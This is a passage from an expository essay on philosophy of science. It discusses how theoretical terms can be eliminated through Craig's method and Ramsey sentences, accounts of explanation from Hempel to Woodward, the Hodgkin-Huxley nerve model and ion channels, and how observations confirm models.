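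A more serious problem for the sceptic is that Craig's method removes only words, and ordinary words can describe unobservable things, as they did in Grover Maxwell's definition of molecules. The model statement "some pieces of matter are too small for anyone to see" would stay on the list if the theory implied it. Bas van Fraassen, himself sceptical about unobservables, rejected Craig's method for this kind of reason. In a passage that Ketland quotes, he called the reduced theory "a hobbled and hamstrung version" of the original theory's description of everything.

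The method may also leave out too much. If Hempel was right that theories imply few observable results without provisoes, and that provisoes need theoretical terms, then many of the predictions scientists make would not appear on the list.

### The Ramsey sentence

The second method comes from Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930. It keeps the structure of the theory but replaces each theoretical term with a variable and puts the words "there exists" in front for each variable. Carnap later arrived at the same idea and presented it in 1955 as his own. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, prints a letter in which Carnap told Hempel that, on reading Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, he looked up its reference to Ramsey's book and found the passage underlined in his own copy.

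A toy theory with two axioms shows how the method works:

1. Every amber rod that someone has just rubbed with wool is charged.
2. Everything that is charged attracts scraps of paper.

"Charged" is the only theoretical term. The two axioms together imply a descriptive law, that every freshly rubbed amber rod attracts scraps of paper. The Ramsey sentence of the theory is:

There exists a property *X* such that every freshly rubbed amber rod has *X*, and everything that has *X* attracts scraps of paper.

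The law follows from this sentence as well. A freshly rubbed rod has *X*, whatever *X* may be, and so it attracts paper.

The same holds for every other observable consequence. Suppose a sentence without the word "charged" follows from the two axioms. The proof can use only what the axioms state about charge, so it remains valid if we replace "charged" with *X* throughout. The conclusion does not mention *X*, so it follows from the claim that some property meets both conditions, which is the Ramsey sentence. Conversely, the axioms imply the Ramsey sentence, because if being charged meets both conditions, then some property does. The theory and its Ramsey sentence therefore have the same observable consequences, and the same argument works for a theory with dozens of theoretical terms.

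The result is a single sentence, so it is far more manageable than Craig's infinite set, but it is still awkward to use. Carnap considered the statement that an object has a mass of five grams. Without the word "mass", a physicist would have to write out the entire theory in which mass occurs, with variables in place of all its theoretical terms, and add that the object stands in the relevant relation to the number five. The method also needs a stronger logic, in which one can state that properties and relations exist, as well as objects. Carnap thought that expressing modern physics this way would take almost all of mathematics.

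Both methods create a further difficulty when scientists combine theories. Suppose one scientist proposes only the first axiom about amber and another proposes only the second. Neither axiom alone implies anything about observable things except truths of logic, so Craig's method yields only those truths from each. The Ramsey sentence of the first axiom is that there is some property that all freshly rubbed rods have. The Ramsey sentence of the second is that there is some property such that everything with it attracts paper. Both are trivially true, and together they do not imply the law, because the two properties may be different. Scientists who eliminated the word "charged" from each theory separately would therefore lose the law that the two original theories together imply.

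Ramsey saw that later additions must go inside the original sentence so that they concern the same *X*. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared a theory's statements to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which do not have a complete meaning by themselves. But scientists who keep adding to the sentence in this way use *X* much as they used the word "charged".

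### Newman's objection

Hempel complained that a Ramsey sentence avoids hypothetical entities only in its wording, since it still states that entities of some kind exist. An older objection is that a Ramsey sentence implies almost nothing about those entities. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that science can reveal only the structure of the physical world, and philosophers later applied it to the Ramsey sentence.

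The objection depends on what may count as a property. In standard logic, any collection of things counts as one, however arbitrary. Let *X* be the collection of freshly rubbed amber rods. Every freshly rubbed rod belongs to *X* by definition, and everything in *X* attracts paper as long as the descriptive law is true. The law alone is therefore enough to make the Ramsey sentence true, so the Ramsey sentence does not preserve the claim that rubbing gives the rods a charge.

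Relations do not help. Suppose that, according to a theory, there are three unobservable particles, the first attracts the second, the second attracts the third, and there is no other attraction among them. The theory's Ramsey sentence is that there are three things and some relation that holds only from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Logicians treat a relation as a set of ordered pairs, so for any three things *a*, *b* and *c*, the set containing just the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *c*) is a relation of the required kind. The Ramsey sentence therefore implies only that there are at least three things. Newman concluded more generally that a claim of pure structure gives no information about the unobservable world except how many things it contains.

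A Ramsey sentence can therefore be true when the theory it came from is false. It also cannot settle questions that the original theory left open. According to the original theory, an unrubbed rod that attracts paper is either charged or not charged. But the rod has one suitable *X*, membership in the collection of freshly rubbed rods plus this one, and lacks another, membership in the collection of freshly rubbed rods alone. So "there is a suitable *X* and this rod has it" and "there is a suitable *X* and this rod lacks it" are both true. They can't be translations of "this rod is charged" and "this rod is not charged", which contradict each other.

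One way to answer Newman is to count only some collections as properties. David Lewis took this approach to a related argument of Putnam's. According to van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), Lewis divided classes into arbitrary and natural ones. If *X* has to be a natural property, the collection of rods that somebody has just rubbed is unlikely to qualify. The Ramsey sentence then becomes a substantial claim that the rods share some real property which makes them attract paper.

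That claim, however, is a model statement without the word "charged". Carnap thought that anyone who asserts the Ramsey sentence still claims that something in the world has all the properties physicists give to the electron. This is true only if the variables range over natural properties, and then the theory keeps its unobservables. If they range over any collection at all, the sentence amounts to little more than the descriptive laws. Either way, the Ramsey sentence does not give an opponent of unobservables a new kind of theory.

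### Hempel's white phosphorus

Craig's axioms and the Ramsey sentence preserve every deduction from observations to observations. Hempel objected that scientists also use theories for inductive inferences, in which the premises make the conclusion probable without implying it. He called this use inductive systematization.

The theory has two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C". Its statements are these:

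- White phosphorus smells of garlic.
- It dissolves in turpentine.
- It dissolves in vegetable oils.
- It dissolves in ether.
- It burns the skin.
- Anything with an ignition temperature of 30 °C bursts into flame in air that a thermometer shows to be warmer than that.
- White phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30 °C.

The only statements about observable things that follow from this theory are truths of logic. The theory describes white phosphorus but gives no observable test sufficient to identify it, so a lump with all five signs might be another substance. If there were no white phosphorus and nothing had that ignition temperature, the theory would be true whatever observable objects did. Craig's method therefore produces only logical truths. The Ramsey sentence is just as empty, because a property that nothing has will satisfy it.

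A chemist can still use the theory to make a prediction. Suppose a lump smells of garlic, dissolves in all three liquids and burns the skin. Each of these signs sometimes occurs without the others, so finding them all together in a substance other than white phosphorus would be a striking coincidence. The chemist concludes that the lump is probably white phosphorus. By the theory, it then ignites at 30 °C, so the chemist predicts that it will burst into flame in a warm room. This inference goes from five observations to a prediction of a sixth by way of two unobservable properties, and neither of the eliminated versions supports it.

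Philosophers argued about the example for years. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela defended versions of the claim that induction needs theoretical terms, while Herbert Bohnert, Clifford Hooker, Wolfgang Stegmüller and James Cornman opposed it. Much of the dispute concerned how Hempel had joined an inductive step to a deductive one, because evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable does not always make its consequences more probable.

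Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a store contains 1,000 lumps of various substances.

| Lumps | Number | Burst into flame in a warm room |
|---|---|---|
| All five signs, white phosphorus | 10 | 10 |
| All five signs, another substance | 40 | 0 |
| Not all five signs | 950 | 500 |

All of Hempel's statements are true of this store. A lump picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being white phosphorus and a 51 per cent chance of bursting into flame. If it shows the five signs, both chances become 10 in 50, or 20 per cent, so the signs support the hypothesis that the lump is white phosphorus but count against the prediction that it will burst into flame.

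If the signs made it 95 per cent probable that the lump was white phosphorus, a fire would be at least 95 per cent probable too. So Hempel's inference can be good, but it needs a premise that his theory does not contain, about how rarely other substances show all five signs.

This gap in Hempel's argument does not rescue Craig's method. The proof that the list of observable consequences preserves all the theory's deductive inferences about observables relied on turning an inference into an "if" sentence, and this does not work for probable inferences. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one owner in ten is left-handed. The sentence "if this ticket wins, its owner is left-handed", read in the standard logical way, is false only if the ticket wins and its owner is right-handed. The chance of that is 0.9 in 1,000, so the sentence is more than 99.9 per cent probable. Yet someone who learns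 that the ticket has won should think there is only a 10 per cent chance that its owner is left-handed. A highly probable "if" sentence may therefore be useless for prediction, so no list of such sentences is sure to preserve a theory's inductive inferences.

Opponents of theoretical terms can reply that the version without those terms could include the probabilities. In the invented store, 10 of the 50 lumps with all five signs burst into flame. "Twenty per cent of lumps with these signs burst into flame in a warm room" is a statistical law about observable things, and it does not mention phosphorus. Chemists who have already heated plenty of such lumps can read the figure off their records. Others will have to work it out from what they believe about white phosphorus, then write it down and discard the reasoning. As with Craig's axioms, the replacement is possible, but somebody has to have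 the theory first. Hempel's example shows that the standard methods of eliminating theoretical terms can lose useful predictions, though it does not prove that induction is impossible without those terms.

### Where the dilemma fails

Hempel concluded that the first premise of the dilemma is false. It would be true if a theory's only purpose were to connect observations deductively, because Craig's method can fully replace a theory for that purpose. But scientists also expect a theory to explain the laws it implies, organise its subject economically, support inductive predictions and suggest new research. Craig's axioms do all of these badly. There are infinitely many of them, they can lose inductive inferences, and they would not lead anyone to try hanging a metal ball beside a pile of lead.

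Hull, whose question had helped to start the argument, also thought hidden variables were useful. In his theory of learning, an animal's response depends on its "habit strength", the lasting effect of earlier training. Without this variable, a psychologist would have to relate today's response directly to last month's training, and Hull found it hard to believe that a stimulus could be causally active long after it had stopped acting on the animal's senses. Habit strength avoids this difficulty because it is a state of the animal at the moment it responds. Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence argued, more practically, that a single function from all the observable conditions to the response would be too complicated to grasp at once, so psychologists have to find it in simpler stages. Hempel accepted that such considerations matter to working scientists, although they do not show that a direct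 law is logically impossible.

The failure of the dilemma does not justify every theoretical term, as Hempel showed with a mock theory of learning. The theory's axioms, *P*, come from an unrelated piece of mathematics, such as a non-Euclidean geometry, and are written in words that have no other meaning. Its correspondence rule is "if *P*, then *L*", where *L* is a set of well-established descriptive laws of learning. Together, the axioms and the rule imply every law in *L*, and the theoretical terms connect with observation in the way that Hempel's definition required. But deleting *P* and keeping *L* would lose nothing of value.

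Thirst was equally unnecessary in the example at the start, where it had one cause and one effect and the two equations could be combined into one. It would be more useful if dry food and salt also raised it, and if it affected how hard the animal would press a lever for water. A psychologist could then use the animal's behavior after a salty meal to predict its behavior after a day without water, and statistical tests could check whether a single hidden quantity accounts for all these effects.

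## What does a mechanism explain that a regularity does not?

Hempel's answer to the theoretician's dilemma relied on the claim that a theory explains the laws it implies. He and Oppenheim had set out his account of explanation ten years earlier in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), where they held that scientists explain something by deriving it from general laws.

Their opening example was a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands too, by much more than the glass. The laws of heat conduction and expansion, together with a description of the thermometer and the water, imply that the column will first drop and then rise.

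Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation of this kind:

1. The conclusion, which describes what happened, follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include at least one general law, and the derivation needs it.
3. Observation or experiment could test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

The conclusion may itself be a law. In their examples, Newton's laws explain Galileo's law of falling bodies, and the wave theory of light explains the law of refraction. They also thought explanation and prediction differ only in timing, since the same derivation predicts an event beforehand and explains it afterwards.

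The thermometer is a persuasive example because the laws in the derivation describe its parts. There is also a law about whole thermometers, which is that the mercury drops and then rises whenever someone plunges one into hot water. This law and the fact that someone has just done so imply the same conclusion and meet all four conditions. But someone puzzled by the drop would still be puzzled, just as Campbell's questioner still wanted to know why all gases expand.

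Hempel and Oppenheim raised a related problem about explaining laws in a footnote and left it unsolved. Kepler's laws follow from a statement that combines them with Boyle's law. The combined statement is more general than Kepler's laws, but it does not explain them.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel excluded some uses of the word "explain" from his account, such as explaining the rules of a contest or the meaning of a cuneiform inscription. But the best-known counterexamples concern why something happened or why it is as it is, and the account was meant to cover those questions.

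### Flagpoles and barometers

A flagpole 10 metres tall casts a shadow 17.3 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle. The height, the angle and the law together explain the length of the shadow. We can also derive the pole's height from the law, the angle and the length of the shadow. This derivation meets all four conditions too, but it does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* concludes that some explanations have a direction, which the derivation account does not capture.

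A barometer raises a different problem. Suppose that a storm follows whenever the reading falls sharply. This law and today's sharp fall imply a storm, but the barometer does not explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both the fall in the reading and the storm. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, describes the same pattern in the nervous system. If one neuron drives two others that do not influence each other, a model can predict the activity of either one from that of the other, but only the neuron that drives them explains their activity.

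The philosopher Wesley Salmon added a case in which a premise is irrelevant. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. It follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

Salmon argued that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Hempel was unwilling to take the idea of a cause for granted, and held that a causal claim implies a regularity linking cause and effect. But a regularity also links the barometer to the storm, so regularity alone can't make something a cause. Some philosophers, such as Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, still treated explanation as derivation, but required good explanations to derive many phenomena from few patterns of argument. Others concluded that an account of explanation should not start from derivation.

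### Psychology's effects

The philosopher Robert Cummins drew a more sweeping conclusion about descriptive laws in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*. Psychologists call most of their laws "effects", and in Cummins's view an effect is something for a theory to explain. In the McGurk effect, for example, the consonant that a listener hears depends partly on how the speaker's mouth appears to move. The effect is well confirmed, but Cummins pointed out that nobody would cite it to explain why a listener heard the wrong consonant, because hearing the wrong consonant in these conditions *is* the McGurk effect. He compared such explanations to the one given by the doctors in Molière's play, who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

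He thought that people overlook this because they confuse explaining data with confirming a law. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of a series of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen:

*λ* = 3645.6 × *n*² ÷ (*n*² − 4)

The wavelength *λ* is in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and *n* is a whole number greater than two. For *n* = 3 the formula gives a red line at 6,562 ångströms. Finding a line there confirms the formula, but the formula does not explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength.

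Cummins also denied that explanation and prediction go together. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. Cummins overstated the point when he claimed that Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions at all, since modern tables use the periods of the moon's and sun's motions, though the size of each component still comes from records at the harbour. His better example is a nail, which gets hot when hammered, even with a cold hammer. A seventeenth-century scientist could have measured how hot the nail became and predicted the next result without being able to explain it, because the accepted theory held that heat is a substance that flows from hotter things to colder ones. The idea that heat is motion explains the effect, but the predictions still come from the measured regularity.

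Psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. Cummins proposed explaining a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones that together produce it, as an assembly line makes a complicated product out of simple tasks. He imagined a machine that multiplies by repeated addition, so 24 × 7 takes it about twice as long as 12 × 7. Another machine uses the method children learn at school, and its time depends on the number of digits. The first machine's procedure explains both its answers and its timing, while a law that stated only its answers would leave the timing as a separate fact.

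A descriptive law can help explain one of its instances, so Cummins went too far when he claimed that no law explains in the way Hempel required, because laws only "tell us what happens". Craver allows that someone might explain why a particular beam of light bends by saying that it passed from one medium into another in which it has a different speed. The law of refraction applies to the beam, and the explanation may be all that the questioner wanted. But the law can't explain why light in general bends this way, because that is the regularity it describes.

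### What a mechanism adds

On Hempel's account, the kinetic theory explains the gas law because the law can be derived from it, but real gases obey the derived law only approximately. For this reason, Wilfrid Sellars thought philosophers had misunderstood how theories relate to laws. They pictured science in layers, with observations at the bottom, descriptive laws above them and theories on top. On this picture, laws explain observations and theories explain only laws, so it is easy to conclude that science could do without theories.

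Sellars denied that there is a separate layer of exact laws for theories to explain. In *The language of theories* (1961), he wrote that theories explain why things obey the laws they do "to the extent that they do". His example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, is that a gas obeys the gas law, roughly speaking, because it *is* a cloud of molecules that behave in certain ways. The same facts about molecules explain why the simple law works well for nitrogen in a large vessel and fails in a very small one.

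An opponent could reply that a chemist can correct the simple gas law without believing in molecules, by fitting van der Waals's equation to measurements. But this chemist still can't explain why nitrogen has the constants it does, which is the question Sellars's claim is about.

Craver locates the explanation in the world. The word "explanation" may refer to a lecture, an equation or somebody's understanding, but it may also refer to whatever produces the phenomenon. In this last sense, a disease that no doctor has noticed already has an explanation. Equations and diagrams explain only as far as they describe the parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon. Craver calls a model "phenomenal" if it describes behaviour without describing what produces it. Many sketches with gaps in them fall between a phenomenal model and a full description of a mechanism. For example, a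 psychologist may say that memory involves encoding, storage and retrieval without knowing how the brain does any of these.

A complete list of a system's parts would not be an explanation either, because most of them may be irrelevant. Craver's example of irrelevance is that people with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, although the colour does not contribute to it. We need some test to tell which factors matter.

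In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. These questions concern interventions. An intervention on *X* changes *X* so that any change in *Y* is due only to the change in *X*. The experimenter must not change *Y* by another route, and the choice of when to intervene must not depend on anything else that affects *Y*.

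This resolves the counterexamples. Putting the barometer in a sealed box and pumping out some air lowers the reading, but no storm follows. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp does not change the pole's height. Bleaching a smoker's fingers does not lower the smoker's risk of cancer.

Woodward's account implies that some regularities explain, not only mechanisms. If someone pushes in the handle of a sealed pump slowly enough that the gas stays at the same temperature, halving the volume doubles the pressure. Boyle's law correctly describes the result of this intervention, so it explains the new pressure. The molecular model lets us answer further questions about what would happen under other changes, such as stronger attraction between the molecules. On this view, mechanisms and regularities differ in how many such questions they let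 us answer, and a regularity that lets us answer none, like the one between barometer readings and storms, does not explain.

### Hodgkin and Huxley's nerve fibre

A nerve signal, or action potential, is a brief change in the voltage across a nerve fibre's outer membrane that travels along the fibre. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained it by the movement of sodium and potassium ions (charged atoms) across the membrane. They studied the giant nerve fibre of the squid with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen level and measures the current. They removed the sodium current by replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water, which let them measure the sodium and potassium currents separately.

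Dividing each ion's current by the voltage that drives it gives a conductance, which measures how easily that ion crosses the membrane. When the experimenters reduced the membrane's resting voltage, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell, while the potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, looked for equations to describe these changes. The potassium conductance rises with a delay but falls without one. They found that they could get this pattern from a quantity *n*, between 0 and 1, by raising it to the fourth power:

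potassium conductance = *G* × *n*⁴

d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*

Here *G* is the highest possible conductance, and *α* and *β* are rates that depend only on the voltage. If *n* starts at 0 and rises towards 1, then after a tenth of its characteristic time it has reached 0.095. Its fourth power is still below 0.0001, so the conductance has hardly started to rise. If *n* starts at 1 and falls towards 0, the conductance drops by a third in the same time.

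The rates, per millisecond, came from fitting curves to the measurements:

*α* = 0.01(*V* + 10) ÷ (exp[(*V* + 10)/10] − 1)

*β* = 0.125 exp(*V*/80)

*V* is the change from the resting voltage in millivolts, with a minus sign when the inside becomes less negative. At rest, *V* is 0, *α* is 0.058 and *β* is 0.125. *n* settles where the two terms balance, at *α*/(*α* + *β*) = 0.32, and *n*⁴ is about 0.01. At *V* = −100, *n* settles at 0.96 and *n*⁴ is 0.86, so the conductance is 84 times its resting value. In one fibre, the conductance rose from 0.24 to 20 units, a factor of 83. This agreement shows only that the curve fits, since that fibre supplied some of the data used to fit the curve.

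Hodgkin and Huxley needed two quantities to describe the sodium conductance, combined as *m*³*h*. When the inside of the nerve becomes less negative, *m* rises quickly and *h* falls more slowly, so the conductance rises and then declines. They added the two ionic currents to a small leakage current and the current that charges the membrane, and used the total to calculate what a nerve would do without the clamp.

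This was a real test of the equations, because nobody had fitted them to nerves whose voltage was free to change. They gave roughly the right shape, size and threshold for the action potential. Its calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, against a measured 21.2. The equations also reproduced an odd effect in which a nerve fires when the experimenter switches *off* a current that has made its inside more negative. Such a current lowers the potassium conductance and raises *h*. Both effects outlast the current, so when the voltage returns to its resting level, more positive charge flows in than out, and the nerve fires.

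The form of the equations suggests a mechanism. Suppose potassium can cross at a given place only when four charged particles are in a certain position, and each is there independently with probability *n*. The probability that all four are there is *n*⁴. Potassium can pass only after all four have moved into position, which explains the delayed rise, but it stops as soon as one moves back, which explains the immediate fall. For sodium, three particles would have to be in position and a fourth, blocking particle out of the way.

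Hodgkin and Huxley warned against believing this interpretation. They thought it "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane", and wrote that the equations' success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the delay better, but they did not think the improvement worth the extra complication. They could also have described sodium with one quantity obeying a more complicated equation, but they used two because that was simpler to apply.

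Hodgkin and Huxley did claim that fairly simple changes in permeability were a sufficient explanation of the nerve's behaviour. This is compatible with their equations being descriptive, because the changes in conductance explain the action potential and the equations merely describe those changes. Craver makes the same point when he says that the equations leave it "utterly mysterious" how the membrane changes its conductance. A statement can therefore help explain one thing and still be a descriptive law that needs explaining.

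### What ion channels added

The 1952 papers do not mention ion channels. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) recounts that many physiologists at the time favoured carriers, molecules that pick up ions and carry them across the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley had rejected one carrier model because it predicted a large outward current before the inward sodium current, and their records showed none. They did not rule out carriers in general. In 1966, when Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong brought papers on "channels" to a conference, the chairman told them they could use the word "provided it did not imply any mechanism!"

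The evidence came from several kinds of experiment. If charged particles in the membrane move, their movement is a small electric current. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current but did not find it, and concluded that it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the sodium current. Physiologists recorded it about 20 years later, at about 2 per cent. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann then pressed a fine glass pipette against a muscle membrane and recorded the current through a patch so small that it held only a few channels. The current rose and fell in abrupt steps as single channels opened and closed. In the 1980s, biologists worked out the make-up of the channel proteins. The sodium channel has four similar sections, each with a segment carrying four to seven positive charges, and the typical potassium channel has four subunits, each with a similar charged segment. When the voltage changes,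 these segments move and the channel opens.

*The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) calls the match between *n*⁴ and the four subunits a remarkable prediction. The match is less impressive because Hodgkin and Huxley remarked that a fifth or sixth power would have fitted better. They chose four for convenience, and would have had no reason to withdraw the equations if the channel had turned out to have five subunits.

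Other details of the 1952 picture were wrong. Particles with only two positions would produce a current that starts at full strength, then dies away along a simple curve. The recorded current takes time to build up and dies away in several stages, so each segment must pass through more than two states. The four segments of a potassium channel move mostly independently at first, but they cooperate in the final step that opens it. Hodgkin and Huxley estimated from the steepness of the conductance curves that six units of charge move for sodium and 4.5 for potassium, but later methods gave 12 to 16 for both.

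The channels explain why the membrane obeys Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to the extent that it does, in Sellars's phrase. One estimate puts 330 sodium channels on every square micrometre of the squid fibre's membrane. Each channel opens and closes abruptly, but a large area contains so many that their average changes smoothly. A tiny patch has too few channels to average out this way, so the smooth curve no longer fits.

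Mechanisms also help predict the effects of interventions that the equations cannot represent. A physiologist could already use the equations to calculate what would happen if the sodium conductance fell to zero, but not what would happen if a positive charge were removed from one segment of a protein. Experimenters later replaced such charges with neutral or negative ones, and the channel became less sensitive to voltage, as expected if the segment is the voltage sensor. The equations represent the decline in sodium conductance only by the factor *h*. Experimenters stopped that decline by applying a protein-cutting enzyme inside the fibre, which destroyed the part that blocks the channel.

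### The case for doing without mechanisms

A mechanistic explanation still relies on regularities. The molecules in a gas obey Newton's laws, and the charged segments of a channel move because electric fields push on charges. Cummins accepted that explanation by parts ends in fundamental physics, where scientists can only state how things are. The advantage of a mechanism is that the regularities it relies on hold far outside the system being explained. Electric fields push on charges everywhere, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley's values for *α* and *β* hold for a squid's nerve fibre at a particular temperature.

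Pierre Duhem denied that physical theories explain anything. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he defined explaining as uncovering the reality beneath appearances. He argued that experiments deal only with appearances, so physicists who want to explain have to borrow their beliefs about matter from metaphysics, where agreement is rare. For Duhem, a theory is a system of mathematical propositions that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. It classifies the laws by deducing them from a few principles. He believed that this classification comes to reflect a real order among things, but that physics can't prove it does.

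Duhem supported his view with the history of physics. He argued that when physicists give up a theory, they keep the part that represents the laws and abandon the part meant to explain them. For instance, they kept the law of refraction after giving up both the idea that light consists of small projectiles and the idea that it is a wave in an elastic medium. The nerve fibre partly fits this pattern, since neuroscientists still use the 1952 equations but have given up the two-position particles. Yet charged parts of the membrane do move and control the flow of ions. A follower of Duhem could reply that channels are now experimental facts, not hypotheses. That would justify not treating a mechanism as known until somebody finds it, but scientists could still propose one. To rule out even proposing mechanisms, Duhem's follower would have to show that claims about hidden parts generally fail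 while the laws survive, and capillaries, molecules and ion channels all count against that.

Epidemiologists have a more practical objection. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung cancer patients in London hospitals were more likely than other patients to smoke, and to smoke heavily. Nobody then knew how smoke causes cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might produce both a liking for cigarettes and a tendency to cancer, in which case smoking would predict cancer without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 without describing any mechanism. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. If smoking had no effect and a gene accounted for the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had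 found such a gene.

Hill (1965) wrote in *The Environment and Disease* that biological plausibility is helpful but is something "we cannot demand", since it depends on what biologists know at the time. David Savitz later defended this approach in *In Defense of Black Box Epidemiology* (1994). The epidemiologists could say what would happen if people stopped smoking, so they had an explanation of many lung cancers by Woodward's standard, but only the beginnings of one by Craver's.

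Marina DiMarco (2021) argued in *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation* that details of the steps between a cause and its effect can make a causal claim feel easier to understand and use, while misleading scientists about how stable the cause is. A cause is stable if it keeps having its effect when the background conditions change. Suppose that a vitamin supplement prevents a disease in one city, and that biochemists then discover the enzyme it acts on. Everyone has the enzyme, so doctors may expect the supplement to work everywhere. But people in another city may already get enough of the vitamin, or may lack something else that a later step requires, and doctors can't learn whether either is true from the discovery of the enzyme.

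A trial of heart drugs shows how badly reasoning from a regularity can go wrong. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many irregular extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide, which block sodium channels in the heart, suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Debra Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they also affected the heart in other ways.

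To predict the result of a new intervention from a mechanism, we have to show that the known parts include every important route from the intervention to the outcome. That is often harder than finding the parts, and for a drug it usually takes a trial. If we rely on a regularity alone, we have to show that it will still hold in the new conditions, and past success is weak evidence of that if the conditions that matter have never varied. Tide tables are reliable because the moon, the sun and the shape of the harbour stay much the same from year to year. If engineers deepen the harbour, the old records may no longer apply. They can collect new ones afterwards, or use the physics of moving water to calculate the change before dredging starts.

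## When does an observation confirm a model and not only the law it predicts?

Experimenters can support Boyle's law by compressing more gases and taking more readings, since each reading is an instance of the law. They can't support the molecular model this way because they don't observe the paths of molecules. Carnap held that observations support a model indirectly. Scientists use correspondence rules to derive descriptive laws from the model, then test those laws by observation. When a derived law passes, the model gains some support too.

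Carnap thought the support is stronger when the derived laws are numerous, varied and apparently unconnected. He held that the "supreme value" of a theory was its power to predict new laws, and that explaining known ones was less important. His example was general relativity, which implied that starlight bends by a certain amount as it passes the sun. Astronomers first measured this bending in 1919. Carnap also listed the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had known about that since 1859 and lacked only an explanation.

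He added that a theory that implies no new laws is logically equivalent to the known laws. Strictly, this is false, since the gas laws do not imply that molecules exist. But such a theory would imply nothing more about observable things than the known laws do, so experimenters could not test it beyond testing those laws.

### Irrelevant claims and auxiliary assumptions

Suppose someone adds to the kinetic theory of gases the claim that there is a diamond at the centre of Neptune. The enlarged theory still implies the gas law, since adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. If a theory gains support whenever a law derived from it passes a test, then pressure readings that agree with the gas law support the enlarged theory, including its claim about the diamond. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. It arises for real theories too. Newton added to his mechanics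 the claim that the centre of the solar system is at absolute rest, although his own laws imply that no experiment could show whether it was.

*The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen 2008) adapts a remedy that Clark Glymour proposed. An experiment tests a claim only if it could have had an outcome that counted against the claim. Take the law *pV* = *RT* with the constant *R* unknown. A first measurement gives *p* = 2, *V* = 3 and *T* = 30, so *R* is 0.2. This does not test the law, because any other readings would have given another value of *R*. A second measurement gives *p* = 3, *V* = 1 and *T* = 15, and *R* is again 0.2. This does test the law, because a temperature of 11 would have given 0.27, but neither measurement could have counted against the diamond.

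As Duhem argued, a model yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the model or at least one of those assumptions is false.

The kinetic theory failed in this way when it predicted specific heats. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat if the gas is free to expand than if its volume is fixed. If its molecules have *n* independent ways of moving that share the energy equally, the ratio of the two amounts of heat is (*n* + 2)/*n*. Small hard balls can move in three directions, which gives 5/3, or about 1.67. If they can also rotate in three ways, the ratio is 1.33. Experiments on common gases gave 1.4. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell concluded that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

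The measurements showed that the hypothesis of molecules, Newton's mechanics and the equal sharing of energy could not all be right. Physicists eventually kept the molecules and gave up the other two. A nitrogen molecule has two atoms, and at room temperature it moves in three directions and rotates about two axes, so *n* is 5 and the ratio is 1.4. It could also vibrate, but in quantum theory vibration takes up energy only in steps, and most collisions at that temperature have too little energy to supply one.

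Duhem thought logic could not tell a physicist which assumption to give up when a prediction fails, and left the choice to good sense. Astronomers who had saved Newton's theory by supposing an unseen planet beyond Uranus tried the same with Mercury. They searched for a planet inside Mercury's orbit but never found one, because in this case Newton's theory itself was at fault.

### The evidence in numbers

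Bayes's theorem gives a way to calculate how much an observation should change the probability of a model. For a model *M* and an observation *E*,

P(*M* given *E*) = P(*M*) × P(*E* given *M*) ÷ P(*E*)

To compare two models, we divide the equation for one by the equation for the other, and P(*E*) cancels. The ratio of the models' probabilities after the observation equals their ratio before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two models.

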